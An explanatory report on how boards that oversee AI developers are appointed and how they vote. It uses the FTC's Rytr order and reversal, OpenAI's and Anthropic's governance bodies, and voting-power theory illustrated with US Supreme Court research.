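# Swing members and appointing power on the boards that oversee AI developers

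## What boards oversee AI developers, and how do they reach decisions?

Several kinds of board review the conduct of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and a few can block a company's plans. Here, "board" means any group of people that reviews or rules on an AI developer's conduct, whatever its official name. Some have four or five members, and others have twenty or forty. Nearly all decide by voting, so in a close case one person's vote can determine what a company may do.

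One such case came before the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a five-member agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing assistant that could also produce customer reviews, often with specific details the user had not provided. In 2024 the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted three to two for a settlement that barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Each of the three was pivotal, meaning that Rytr would have faced no ban if that member had voted the other way.

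The ban lasted about a year. In December 2025 the FTC, by then down to two commissioners, reopened the order and set it aside by a 2-0 vote. It said that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. It reported no new facts about Rytr. A White House plan from July 2025 had told the agency to review its old orders with AI in mind. By the time of that vote, one of the three commissioners who approved the ban had resigned and the President had dismissed the other two.

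### The kinds of board

The boards closest to AI developers are committees within the companies themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee made up of directors. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which had previously only made recommendations, could now delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024. An earlier board had briefly dismissed him as chief executive in 2023.

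Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on AI safety inside and outside government. That makes five members if the earlier four have all stayed.

Other companies use committees of employees. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which had about 20 members in 2023, advises the company's leadership on AI. Such committees know the company well, but senior managers can disband them, a weakness that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023).

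In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as having five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors and, in time, a majority of them. They do not vote on products, but they can influence whether a model is held back through their choice of the directors who decide. Anthropic said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

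Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known outside board set up by a company. It reviews decisions about what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models, but it is relevant here because Meta also develops AI and few companies have given outsiders as much authority over their decisions. Other attempts went badly, including Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google closed a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them.

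A contract between two companies can also create a board. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its largest investors, agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most work. Such a panel decides only one question, and its authority comes only from the contract.

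Governments oversee AI developers through commissions such as the FTC, which have legal powers over companies in general. They also appoint scientific panels, which assess evidence but cannot give companies orders. The European Union's AI Act provides for one. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Most members are academics, but some work for companies that develop AI, including a research director at Meta and a research leader at Google DeepMind.

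For any of these boards, it is worth asking who appoints the members, who can remove them, how many votes a decision requires, what happens if the members reach no decision, and whether the board's decisions bind the company.

### Filling and emptying the seats

The appointing authority is the person or body that chooses a board's members. For the FTC it is the President, whose nominees need the Senate's consent. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors. Meta used a formation committee to choose the Oversight Board's first members and left later selection to a committee of that board. Schuett and colleagues favour handing selection to the board, because a company that keeps choosing the members can steer the board over time. However, members who choose their own successors will probably choose people who think as they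 do, so the first appointing authority's views may still influence the board after its formal role ends.

Appointments at OpenAI involve more steps. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) leaves the nonprofit in control of the for-profit company. Delaware's attorney general secured commitments that give the nonprofit sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq's summary. The safety committee's members therefore come from the same body that chooses those directors.

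The field that these authorities draw on is also narrow: Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee in 2026, was one of Anthropic's five original trustees.

A member who serves at will can be dismissed without a reason, while removal for cause requires a type of reason listed in the rules. The FTC's founding statute allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these, telling them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, so FTC commissioners now serve at will. But on the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*,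 the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

For company boards, Schuett and colleagues recommend that removal should require both a special majority and a special reason, and that a member's vote on a substantive question should never count as such a reason. Term length also matters. FTC commissioners have seven-year terms, but these offer little security because the President can dismiss commissioners at any time. Anthropic's trustees have one-year terms, so the other trustees can replace one without a removal power by electing someone else when the year ends.

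### Votes, quorums and ties

Most boards decide by majority, which can mean a majority of all members or of those present. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes. If only seven members attend and the rules count those present, four votes are enough. The Oversight Board counts the members present.

A quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Together with the majority rule, it determines how few members can act for the whole board. In 1967 the Supreme Court reviewed an FTC order decided by three of the five commissioners, only two of whom had found one of the violations. A lower court had refused to enforce that part of the order because it thought three of the five commissioners had to agree. The Supreme Court disagreed because three commissioners were a quorum and two were a majority of that quorum.

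The FTC has since lowered its quorum through a rule that the commissioners adopted in 2005, according to Kelley Drye's *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*, a law firm's analysis from March 2025. A quorum is now a majority of the members who are in office and have not recused themselves from the matter because of a conflict of interest, so vacant seats no longer count. With five commissioners in office the quorum is three; with two in office it is two, and both must agree. This rule allowed the five-seat commission to undo the Rytr order with two votes. Three seats were still vacant when the Senate held a hearing on a new nominee on December 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026).

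The outcome of a board's vote depends on its blocs, which are groups of members who reliably vote together, and on its centre, the members who belong to no bloc. The law allows at most three FTC commissioners from one party, so a full commission usually divides three to two by party. In the Rytr vote, the three Democrats outvoted the two Republicans. If both parties always voted as blocs, there would be no centre, and the larger party would win every time. The Rytr vote alone cannot show that they do, since commissioners of different parties may agree on most matters and split on a few.

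Boards can also fail to decide. After the FTC's Democratic chair resigned in early 2025, the commission had two members from each party for some weeks. Its voting rule, which LegalFix's *Conduct of business* reproduces, requires a majority of the participating commissioners for any action, so a proposal fails on a two-two vote. The Rytr order would have failed on a tie if one of its three supporters had been recused. When the FTC lacks a quorum, its general counsel or individual commissioners may take a few steps, such as accepting a settlement, under narrow conditions.

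Who benefits from a deadlock depends on what happens if the board does nothing. At the FTC a tie helps the company, because without an order it carries on as before. If a company needed a board's approval to release a model, a tie would instead block the release. OpenAI's committee seems closer to the FTC. Kolter told the Associated Press that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most…*). If the committee must act to stop a launch, a deadlock lets the launch go ahead. Schuett and colleagues make the related point that a board will lean towards inaction if it requires too many votes or too many members present.

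### Binding and advisory decisions

A company must follow a board's binding decisions but may ignore its advisory ones. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues counted Meta's Oversight Board as the only ethics board whose decisions were binding in practice. Even binding decisions have limited legal force, because an outside board binds a company through a contract. A company that refuses to comply faces at most liability for breach of contract, and nobody can force it to restore a post or withdraw a model based on the board's decision alone.

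Advisory boards have some influence because they can publish their advice and their members can resign in protest, as members of Axon's board did. These actions work best when the company cares about its reputation and the public hears of the dispute, so a confidential advisory board has very little leverage.

Anthropic's trust can choose directors without the company's agreement, but under the 2023 design a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

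| Board | Who fills the seats | Who can empty them | Votes that decide | Does the decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation, from its own directors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | It can delay a release, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023 design) | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who elect their successors | Not disclosed; terms last one year | Not disclosed | Yes, on the choice of directors |
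| Meta's Oversight Board (2023 rules) | Trustees whom Meta appoints, on proposals from a committee of the board | The same committee recommends removals; terms last three years | A majority of the members present | Yes, on individual pieces of content |
| FTC | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President, at will since June 2026 | A majority of the participating commissioners | Yes, by law |

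The gaps in the table are part of a wider lack of disclosure. Most of these boards publish no vote counts. The FTC is the exception, and its dissenting commissioners also explain their reasons in writing. The Oversight Board does not release minutes of its meetings, although it has sometimes let reporters attend. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether OpenAI's committee had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a committee has never objected to anything or has forced changes to every model, or whether a decision was unanimous or passed by a single vote.

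The available evidence on company boards is their written rules, their membership lists and the occasional public dispute. It shows who could be decisive, but not how often anyone has been. Counts of how members vote come mostly from courts, arbitration tribunals and regulators, whose members are appointed and hold office under different rules from those for a company's safety committee.

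## When does one member's vote settle the outcome?

A board's rules and some assumption about what its members want are enough to work out who could settle a vote. The best-known result of this kind comes from the Scottish economist Duncan Black. In *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948), he considered a committee voting on motions about one topic and proved that, under certain conditions, it will adopt the motion its median member prefers. The median member is the one with equal numbers of colleagues on either side when all the members' views lie on a single scale.

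### The member in the middle

Suppose five members of a safety committee disagree about when to release a new model. One would release it immediately, one would wait three weeks, one six weeks and one twelve weeks, and one would never release it.

The member who wants six weeks is the median. If the committee votes between six weeks and a longer delay, say ten weeks, the three members who want six weeks or less vote for six. If the alternative is shorter, say four weeks, the three members who want six weeks or more vote for six. So six weeks is the only option that beats every other in a two-way vote.

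The committee's choice doesn't depend on how far the other members are from the middle. If the member who would block the model asked for twenty weeks instead, the committee would still choose six. But if a successor who wanted two weeks replaced that member, the five preferences would be none, two, three, six and twelve weeks, and the committee would choose three. An appointing authority therefore gains a lot by replacing a member on one side of the median with someone on the other side, but nothing by replacing a strict member with a stricter one.

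Black's result depends on an odd number of members, a simple majority and sincere voting, meaning each member votes for whichever of the two options they prefer. If the member who would block the model leaves and the seat stays empty, the vote between a four-week and a five-week delay is tied two to two, and the tie-breaking rule determines the outcome.

The views must also fit on one scale, and each member must like options less the further they lie from that member's favourite. Suppose a board of three is choosing between release, delay and block. One member ranks them in that order. Another prefers delay, then block, then release. The third thinks a delay would cost money and achieve nothing, so prefers block, then release, then delay. Release then beats delay by two votes to one, delay beats block, and block beats release, so no option beats both of the others. If the chair puts two options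 to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can choose the result by choosing the order.

Similar trouble arises when members disagree about two things at once, such as how long to delay a model and how much to publish about its risks. Black's result does not cover such cases, but Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) found a partial substitute in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. Under certain conditions on how voters' views are spread, no alternative can defeat the average voter's favourite option if a change needs 64% of the votes. On a board of five, that would mean four votes, since three are only 60%. But the theorem suits large electorates better than boards, because the views of five people rarely meet those conditions.

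### Counting the votes in which a member is pivotal

People who write a board's rules usually do not know what its future members will want. The Banzhaf measure does not require this knowledge, because it is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which a given member's vote decides the outcome. Lionel Penrose proposed the idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reached it independently in 1965, according to *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003).

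On a board with an odd number of members that decides by simple majority, a member is pivotal only when the others split evenly. On a board of three, the other two can vote in four ways: both for, both against, or one for and one against in either order. They split in two of the four, so the share of cases in which a member is pivotal is 0.5. On a board of five, the other four can vote in 16 ways and split evenly in six of them, so the share is 6/16, or 0.375. On a board of seven, the other six split evenly in 20 of 64 possible votes, so the share is 0.3125. For any odd number of members n, the share is the number of ways to pick (n − 1)/2 people from the other n − 1, divided by 2 to the power n − 1.

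The same number is the probability that a member will be pivotal if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. Felsenthal and Machover also express it as a sum of money. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the members. On a five-member board with simple majority, control of one vote is worth up to £375,000 to this investor.

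The result changes sharply if all five members must agree. A given member is then pivotal only when the other four all vote in favour, which is one case in 16, or 0.0625. Yet each member now has a veto, which sounds like more power. The sociologist James Coleman resolved this in 1971 by separating the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Felsenthal and Machover define the first as the chance that a member is pivotal given that a proposal passes, and the second as the chance that a member is pivotal given that it fails. For a board of five, with every possible vote equally likely, the figures are as follows.

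| Votes needed | Banzhaf measure | Share of proposals that pass | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Four of five | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Five of five | 0.0625 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

When a board must be unanimous, a member can stop every proposal that would otherwise pass, but can rescue only one in 31 of those that fail. As with ties, the effect on a safety board depends on what happens by default. Any one member can stop a release that needs the board's approval, but a worried member has almost no influence if the release goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it.

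The main alternative is the Shapley–Shubik index. Dubey and Shapley (1979) explain in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* that if members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, a member's score is the share of possible orders in which that member's support makes the proposal pass. The scores always add up to 1, so each of five equal members scores 0.2 whether the board needs three votes or five, and the index cannot show the differences in the table.

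When members have unequal votes, the number of votes can be a poor guide to power. In the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes, so its measure was zero. Under simple majority, someone with just over half the votes, as Anthropic's founders have on most questions put to shareholders, has a measure of 1 and everyone else has zero. Three members of a five-member board who always vote together have the same effect.

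### When three votes are not enough

Requiring four votes out of five also changes which member matters. Suppose the company in the safety committee example has already planned a four-week delay, which will stand unless the committee changes it. The median member proposes six weeks. The member who wants twelve weeks and the member who wants a permanent block agree, but the member who wants three weeks and the member who wants no delay prefer the company's plan. The proposal gets three votes, which is enough to pass under simple majority but not under the four-vote rule.

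The committee cannot shorten the delay either, because only two members want less than four weeks. To lengthen a delay, the committee needs the vote of the member who wants three weeks, and to shorten one, it needs the vote of the member who wants twelve. These two members are pivotal instead of the single median member, and any default between three and twelve weeks will stand. Under a unanimity rule, the committee could not change any delay, because the member who wants no delay would vote against lengthening it and the member who wants a permanent block would vote against shortening it.

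*Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, applies this reasoning to the US Congress. A bill may need three-fifths of the Senate to end a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote is the one that gets a bill over these higher thresholds, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. This would explain why Congress is often deadlocked even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and why the bills that do pass usually have support from both parties.

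Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that moderate defaults are hard to move, but extreme ones can move a long way. If the company planned no delay at all, the member who wants three weeks would support a delay, and so would everyone who wants a longer one. If this member preferred whichever option was closer to three weeks, four members would vote for any delay of less than six weeks. A company that expects a strict committee might therefore do better to offer a modest delay voluntarily, because a small concession can make the default too moderate to change.

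Krehbiel's theory assumes that policies fall on a single scale, that there is no party discipline and that members can freely amend bills. The first two assumptions may hold better on a small committee than in Congress, but the third may not.

### Who frames the question

The median member settles the outcome only if somebody can propose what that member wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who put a budget to voters as a yes-or-no question. If the voters reject the budget, a fallback applies, such as the previous year's spending or no spending. Because no other proposal is coming, the median voter will accept anything better than the fallback. A worse fallback therefore lets the officials win approval for a larger budget.

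A committee chair could use the same method. Suppose the company will release its model at once unless the committee acts, and only the chair, who wants a long delay, can make proposals. If the median member simply wants a delay as close to six weeks as possible, this member will prefer eleven weeks to none, so the chair can get eleven weeks with three votes. If the company had already promised four weeks, the median member would reject any delay longer than eight.

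The company can have this power too, even over a board that must approve every release. Suppose it applies for immediate release, and the only alternative is no release. The members who want three-week and six-week delays may well prefer immediate release to a permanent block. If they do, the application passes, although four of the five members wanted to hold the model back. The board's power to approve releases is therefore weaker than it looks if members can only vote yes or no. If any member can amend the application, someone can propose a six-week delay and win.

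Romer and Rosenthal also concluded that voters can be better off if officials can raise some tax without their approval, a result they called seemingly perverse. This is because the officials can then no longer threaten voters with having no public services at all. They suggested Oregon as a possible test of their theory, since school boards there needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. The limit depended on spending in 1916 and rose by 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons that no current official controlled.

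For a board that reviews AI models, a better fallback would be to release a model with standard safeguards when members cannot agree on it. Neither a company that wanted an unconditional release nor a chair who wanted a long delay could then pressure the median member with the threat of an extreme alternative.

Whoever controls the agenda can also prevent a vote by not proposing one. If a board can vote only on what managers propose, and the managers are happy with what will happen by default, they have no reason to bring the question to the board, and it will never vote on it. The expert panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is in roughly this position, because OpenAI chooses whether and when to declare that it has built AGI.

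The theory is limited because Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote and a proposer who knows what every voter wants. In *The Setter Model* (1990), Rosenthal wrote that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". A committee that meets every month can reject a bad proposal and wait for a better one, but the voters in the 1978 theory could not. Waiting is less useful shortly before a launch, especially if the AI model will be released unless the committee acts.

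### A vote inside a larger process

A board's decision is often only one step, because the company's directors may have to confirm it or managers may be free to ignore it. A member decides the final result only if the member is pivotal on the board and the board is decisive, meaning that the opposite vote by the board would have changed the final result. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) sets out the rule for two-stage elections. If the member being pivotal and the board being decisive are independent events, the member's chance of deciding the final result is the product of their probabilities.

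A member of a five-member board that decides by simple majority has a Banzhaf measure of 0.375. If the company would do the same thing regardless of the board's ruling in four cases out of five, the member's chance of deciding the final result falls to 0.375 × 0.2, or 0.075. A member of a nine-member board whose rulings always bind has a better chance, 0.273, despite having a smaller share of the vote.

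The independence condition can easily fail. Suppose a board hears 100 cases, one member is pivotal in 30, and the board is decisive in 40. If the two are unrelated, the member should decide the final result in about 12 cases. But a company may follow its board only when the members are nearly unanimous, because overruling a divided board is less embarrassing. The member is then never pivotal when the board is decisive, and the true number is zero. If the company instead defers to the board on exactly the questions that divide it, the number could be as high as 30. The correct calculation uses the chance that the member is pivotal when the board is decisive, and outsiders rarely have the records to estimate it.

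Banzhaf had used a two-stage calculation of this sort in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968) to analyze the Electoral College, through which Americans choose their president state by state. He concluded that the system gave citizens of large states too much voting power. That conclusion depended on treating votes as coin flips, an assumption Gelman and colleagues later tested.

### Real votes are not coin flips

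If voters chose independently and at random, their differences would largely cancel out in a large state, and a state with four times as many voters would typically have half the percentage margin. But in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins hardly depended on the size of the state. Gelman and colleagues then removed the shared swings of opinion from the data by setting each election's national result to an exact tie and reassigning districts to states at random. After these changes, margins shrank with state size almost exactly as independent random voting predicts. The assumption of independence had failed because events such as recessions and scandals move many voters in the same direction at once.

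Board members are also subject to shared influences, and *A behavioral power index* (Kaniovski and Leech 2009) measures how much these matter in a small group, the US Supreme Court. It uses 2,209 cases decided by three sets of nine justices between the 1950s and 2005 to estimate how often the other eight split evenly, so that a given justice's vote decided the case. If the justices voted by coin flip, the figure would be 0.273. The 27 estimates ran from 0.009 to 0.142, so even the highest was only about half the coin-flip figure.

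The nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court mostly agreed with one another. In a 2007 working paper, Kaniovski and Leech estimated that they voted like 1.5 to 2.2 people deciding independently, depending on the period. Those estimates are specific to the court, whose justices serve for life and rule on legal questions. Members of a company's safety committee probably vote at least as much alike, since one authority usually chooses them all and they depend on the same staff for information. The Banzhaf measure, which assumes that members vote independently, is therefore likely to exaggerate how often a single member of such a committee decides the outcome.

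Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, object to counting only pivotal votes. When a board of three votes 3–0, no member is pivotal, because the result would be the same if any one of them had switched sides. But it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped to cause it. Their measure gives each member partial credit. A 3–0 vote could have been a 2–1 vote in three ways, and each member would have been pivotal in two of them, so each gets a score of two-thirds. A member who joins a unanimous vote to release a dangerous model therefore shares the blame, even though that member could not have stopped the release alone.

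Felsenthal and Machover accept that the Banzhaf measure does not describe how known people vote on known issues, but defend it as a description of the rules. Someone designing a board has to choose its size and the number of votes a decision needs before knowing who will sit on it or what they will disagree about, and should ignore the current members' preferences because those members will leave. New York's courts used the measure this way to judge local systems of weighted voting, according to Walther's 1970s thesis, *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*. The objection that issues can have several dimensions applies to Black's median and Krehbiel's pivots, but not to the Banzhaf measure, which needs no scale.

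The defence is convincing for comparing rules but much weaker for predicting who will have influence on a particular board. The members' records and who appoints them are better evidence for that, when they are available.

Critics of the measure also pointed out that the European Union's Council of Ministers usually negotiated until nearly everyone agreed, so the final vote was often a formality. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the voting rule still shapes the negotiation, because every member knows who could be outvoted. The same is probably true of a safety committee that never takes a formal vote. If three votes are enough to delay a model, two members who want to release it must offer something to a third.

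## What happens when a board's centre shrinks or its seats stand empty?

How much a swing member can ask for depends on how many colleagues could supply the same vote. When a board has several uncommitted members, each side can choose which of them to work with. As the centre shrinks, each side has fewer members to choose from, until either one person holds the only uncommitted vote or the larger bloc has a majority on its own.

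### A nine-member board loses its centre

A hypothetical nine-member board decides by simple majority. It has two blocs that always vote against each other, and centrists who vote as if by tossing a coin. At first, the two blocs and the centre have three members each. A bloc wins if at least two centrists join it, which happens half the time. Each centrist is pivotal when the other two split, which also happens half the time.

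Suppose one centrist retires and the appointing authority gives the seat to a loyal member of the first bloc. That bloc now has four members, the other has three, and two centrists remain. The larger bloc needs only one of them, so it wins three votes in four. Yet each centrist is still pivotal half the time, whenever the other one sides with the smaller bloc, so measuring only the centrists' influence would not show that the board had tilted.

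The next retirement from the centre matters even more. If the seat goes to the smaller bloc, each bloc has four members and the last centrist decides every vote. If it goes to the larger bloc, that bloc has five members and wins every vote, so the last centrist is never pivotal, despite holding the same views as before.

| Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Centre | How often each centrist is pivotal | How often the larger bloc wins |
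|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Half the time | Half the time (the blocs are equal) |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Half the time | Three votes in four |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Always | Half the time (the blocs are equal) |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Never | Always |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | No centrists left | Always |

Real centrists lean one way or the other, but a lone centrist between two blocs of four still decides every case. If the centrist sides with one bloc seven times in ten, that bloc wins seven times in ten.

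When a nine-member board splits into blocs of five and four, influence shifts to the members of the majority bloc. If those five first vote among themselves and then all support the result, three people can decide for the whole board. If discipline is weaker, the member closest to the other side matters most, because that member's defection gives the other side a majority.

A sixth seat removes most of that threat. If each member of the majority bloc votes with the other side in one case out of ten, independently of the others, and the smaller bloc always holds together, a bloc of five loses about 41% of cases. A bloc of six loses only when at least two members defect in the same case, which happens about 11% of the time.

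### Measuring the middle of the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court has nine members and decades of published votes, and researchers have used them to ask which justice matters most.

Edelman and Chen's *The Most Dangerous Justice* (1996) adapted the Banzhaf measure of voting power by counting the coalitions that Supreme Court justices had actually formed instead of every possible combination of votes. *The Most Dangerous Justice Rides into the Sunset* (2007) extended the work to the eleven terms from 1994 to 2004, during which the Court's membership did not change. Its simplest index is each justice's share of the places in the different five-member majorities that formed. Equal influence would give each justice 11.1%, and Anthony Kennedy had the highest share, at 13.8%.

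Edelman and Chen's stricter index credits a justice only if the threat to leave a majority is believable, meaning that the other four members of that majority have at some point formed a coalition without that justice. On this index, David Souter, one of the Court's more liberal members, led with 17.5%, ahead of Kennedy with 14.3%. Sandra Day O'Connor, whom the press usually described as the swing justice, scored 10.3%. Edelman and Chen concluded that Souter was unusually flexible about whom he joined.

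The rankings changed a lot, though. Ruth Bader Ginsburg topped the list in the 1996 article but finished below average in 2007. Two terms were too few to identify the most powerful member of a court that decides dozens of cases a year. A committee that votes a few times a year would take much longer to yield a reliable ranking.

*The Median Justice on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Martin, Quinn and Epstein, 2005) uses a statistical model to place every justice since 1937 on one scale from liberal to conservative, based on who voted with whom, and to estimate the probability that a particular justice was the median. In *The “Rehnquist” Court*, the same three researchers put that probability at 0.999 for O'Connor in the 2003 term. Ten years earlier, Kennedy was the most likely median, but only about three times as likely as O'Connor.

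They also found that the median can move while every seat stays filled. The same nine justices sat from the 1994 term to the 2003 term, yet the median drifted steadily to the left. In 2003 the Court upheld a law school's use of race in admissions. According to the model, the 1993 Court had only a 0.24 probability of reaching that result, and the probability did not pass 0.5 until 2001. An appointing authority that secures the median seat therefore cannot count on keeping it.

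Epstein and Jacobi (2008), in *Super Medians*, found that median justices on the US Supreme Court were not equally powerful, which suggests that influence does not come from the median position alone. They identified the median in each term from 1953 to 2006, leaving out 1969, when the Court had eight members. On average, the medians were in the majority in 89% of all cases but in only about 73% of those decided by one vote. Kennedy, the median in the 2006 term, was on the winning side of all 24 five-to-four cases, while Hugo Black, the median in the 1965 term, was on the winning side of five out of ten.

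Their proposed explanation is the distance between the median's neighbours on either side. Black had close neighbours, so either side could assemble five votes without him. Kennedy stood alone between four liberals and four conservatives. Their model predicted that the median would be in the majority in about 62% of cases decided by one vote when the distance was smallest, and in 88% when it was largest. The predicted share of major opinions that the median wrote rose from about 7% to 32%. Six justices qualified as "super medians" in at least one term, and several of them were weak medians in other terms, which suggests that position mattered more than personality.

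The same reasoning applies to the five-member safety committee whose members want delays of zero, three, six and twelve weeks and a permanent block. No other member's view is close to that of the member who wants six weeks. If a successor who wants five weeks replaces the member who wants three, the median stays at six, but a company that cannot persuade the median on some point now has someone else to approach. Epstein and Jacobi conclude that a president who cannot replace a powerful median can still weaken that person by appointing somebody with similar views.

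The exact figures should be trusted only so far, for two reasons. The scale comes from the justices' votes, so a justice who often breaks ties between two camps will look isolated partly because of those tie-breaking votes. Lauderdale and Clark (2012) also point out in *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices* that nine voters reveal much more about the order of their views than about the distances between them. They doubt comparisons across decades as well, because the scores rank the Court that established a right to abortion in 1973 as the most conservative since 1937.

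Their larger objection is that there may be no single median. For each of 4,186 divided decisions from 1953 to 2006, they estimated the order of the justices separately, giving most weight to cases close in subject and time. This predicted votes better than a single order for all cases. Between late 1967 and early 1969, for example, Black was the most conservative justice on criminal procedure and civil rights but the third most liberal on the remaining cases.

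Edelman and Chen raised a similar doubt. A true median should be in every five-to-four majority, yet O'Connor dissented in about a fifth of those cases in the 2000 and 2001 terms. A board that reviews both cybersecurity and effects on children may well have a different pivotal member for each.

### From a majority of five to a majority of six

In October 2020 Amy Coney Barrett took Ruth Bader Ginsburg's seat on the US Supreme Court, raising the number of justices appointed by Republican presidents from five to six. In 2022 the Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion. Chief Justice John Roberts wanted to uphold the state law at issue without going that far. On the earlier Court, his vote and those of the four liberals would have preserved the right, but after Barrett joined, the other five justices could overturn it without him.

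All six Republican appointees on the Supreme Court outvoted all three Democratic ones in five rulings in the term that ended in 2023 and 11 the year after, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. Fritze (2026), in *Takeaways from a divisive Supreme Court term that expanded Trump’s power*, reports that the count then fell to six before rising to 13 of 58 cases in the term that ended in mid-2026. No single justice was pivotal in any of these cases, since one switch would have left a majority of five.

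The Supreme Court's liberal justices now need two conservatives to win, where they once needed one. They found three in February 2026, when the Court struck down President Trump's global tariffs, as Fritze (2026) reported in *It’s a 6-3 Supreme Court*. Such splits were not unusual. In *A Conservative Court, not a Trump Court*, Shapiro, a conservative legal commentator, counted eleven cases that term in which three or four Republican appointees dissented. He rejects the view that the Court has two wings with one or two swing votes between them. His count supports this for much of the Court's work, including the 25 unanimous rulings, but each bloc voted together in many of the most contested cases.

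A larger majority also makes it harder to tell who is influential. Roberts almost always voted with the majority that term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court term shows contrast between justices who dominate arguments versus decisions*. He may have shaped the rulings, or he may only have agreed with them. When majorities have six or more votes, being on the winning side is weak evidence of power.

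### What a strong swing member does to a board

People who argue before a board with one swing member aim their arguments at that member. Epstein and Jacobi quote the lawyer Kathleen Sullivan, who described the briefs in a case about detainees at Guantánamo Bay as "love letters to Justice Kennedy". Kennedy then wrote the opinion for a majority of five. Lawyers make such appeals in public documents that the other side can answer, but managers briefing an AI company's safety committee can tailor their case to one member in private.

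Swing members may also produce narrow rulings. O'Connor preferred to decide no more than a case required. Edelman and Chen suggest that this won her majorities for an outcome but fewer allies for her reasoning. That makes a decision harder to apply later. If three members of a safety committee agree to delay a model but give three different reasons, the company learns little about what its next model must do.

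Rules that depend on one person's vote are also fragile. In 2000 O'Connor was in the five-member majority that struck down Nebraska's ban on one method of abortion. She retired in 2006, and a year later the Court upheld a similar federal ban. Edelman and Chen attribute the change to her departure. In a 2019 discussion, *Panel 6*, the law professor Sasha Volokh argued that such a reversal is evidence of how important the departed justice was, because the rule could not have existed without that vote. The possibility of a reversal also gives a company that plans years ahead a reason to wait for a member to retire.

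The argument for a swing member is that both blocs have to moderate their demands to win the deciding vote. Epstein and Jacobi quote the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson, who hold that a median justice tends to push a court's work back towards the centre. This follows from Black's theorem if the swing member's views are in the middle.

Kennedy's record shows why that condition matters. Jonathan Adler, another law professor on the 2019 panel, said that Kennedy was usually a moderate conservative, but not on the issues he cared about most. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 case that lifted limits on companies' election spending, he was arguably the justice furthest to the right. He also made the Court's bold rulings for same-sex marriage possible. A member who splits their votes evenly between the blocs looks moderate on average but may take a strong position every time.

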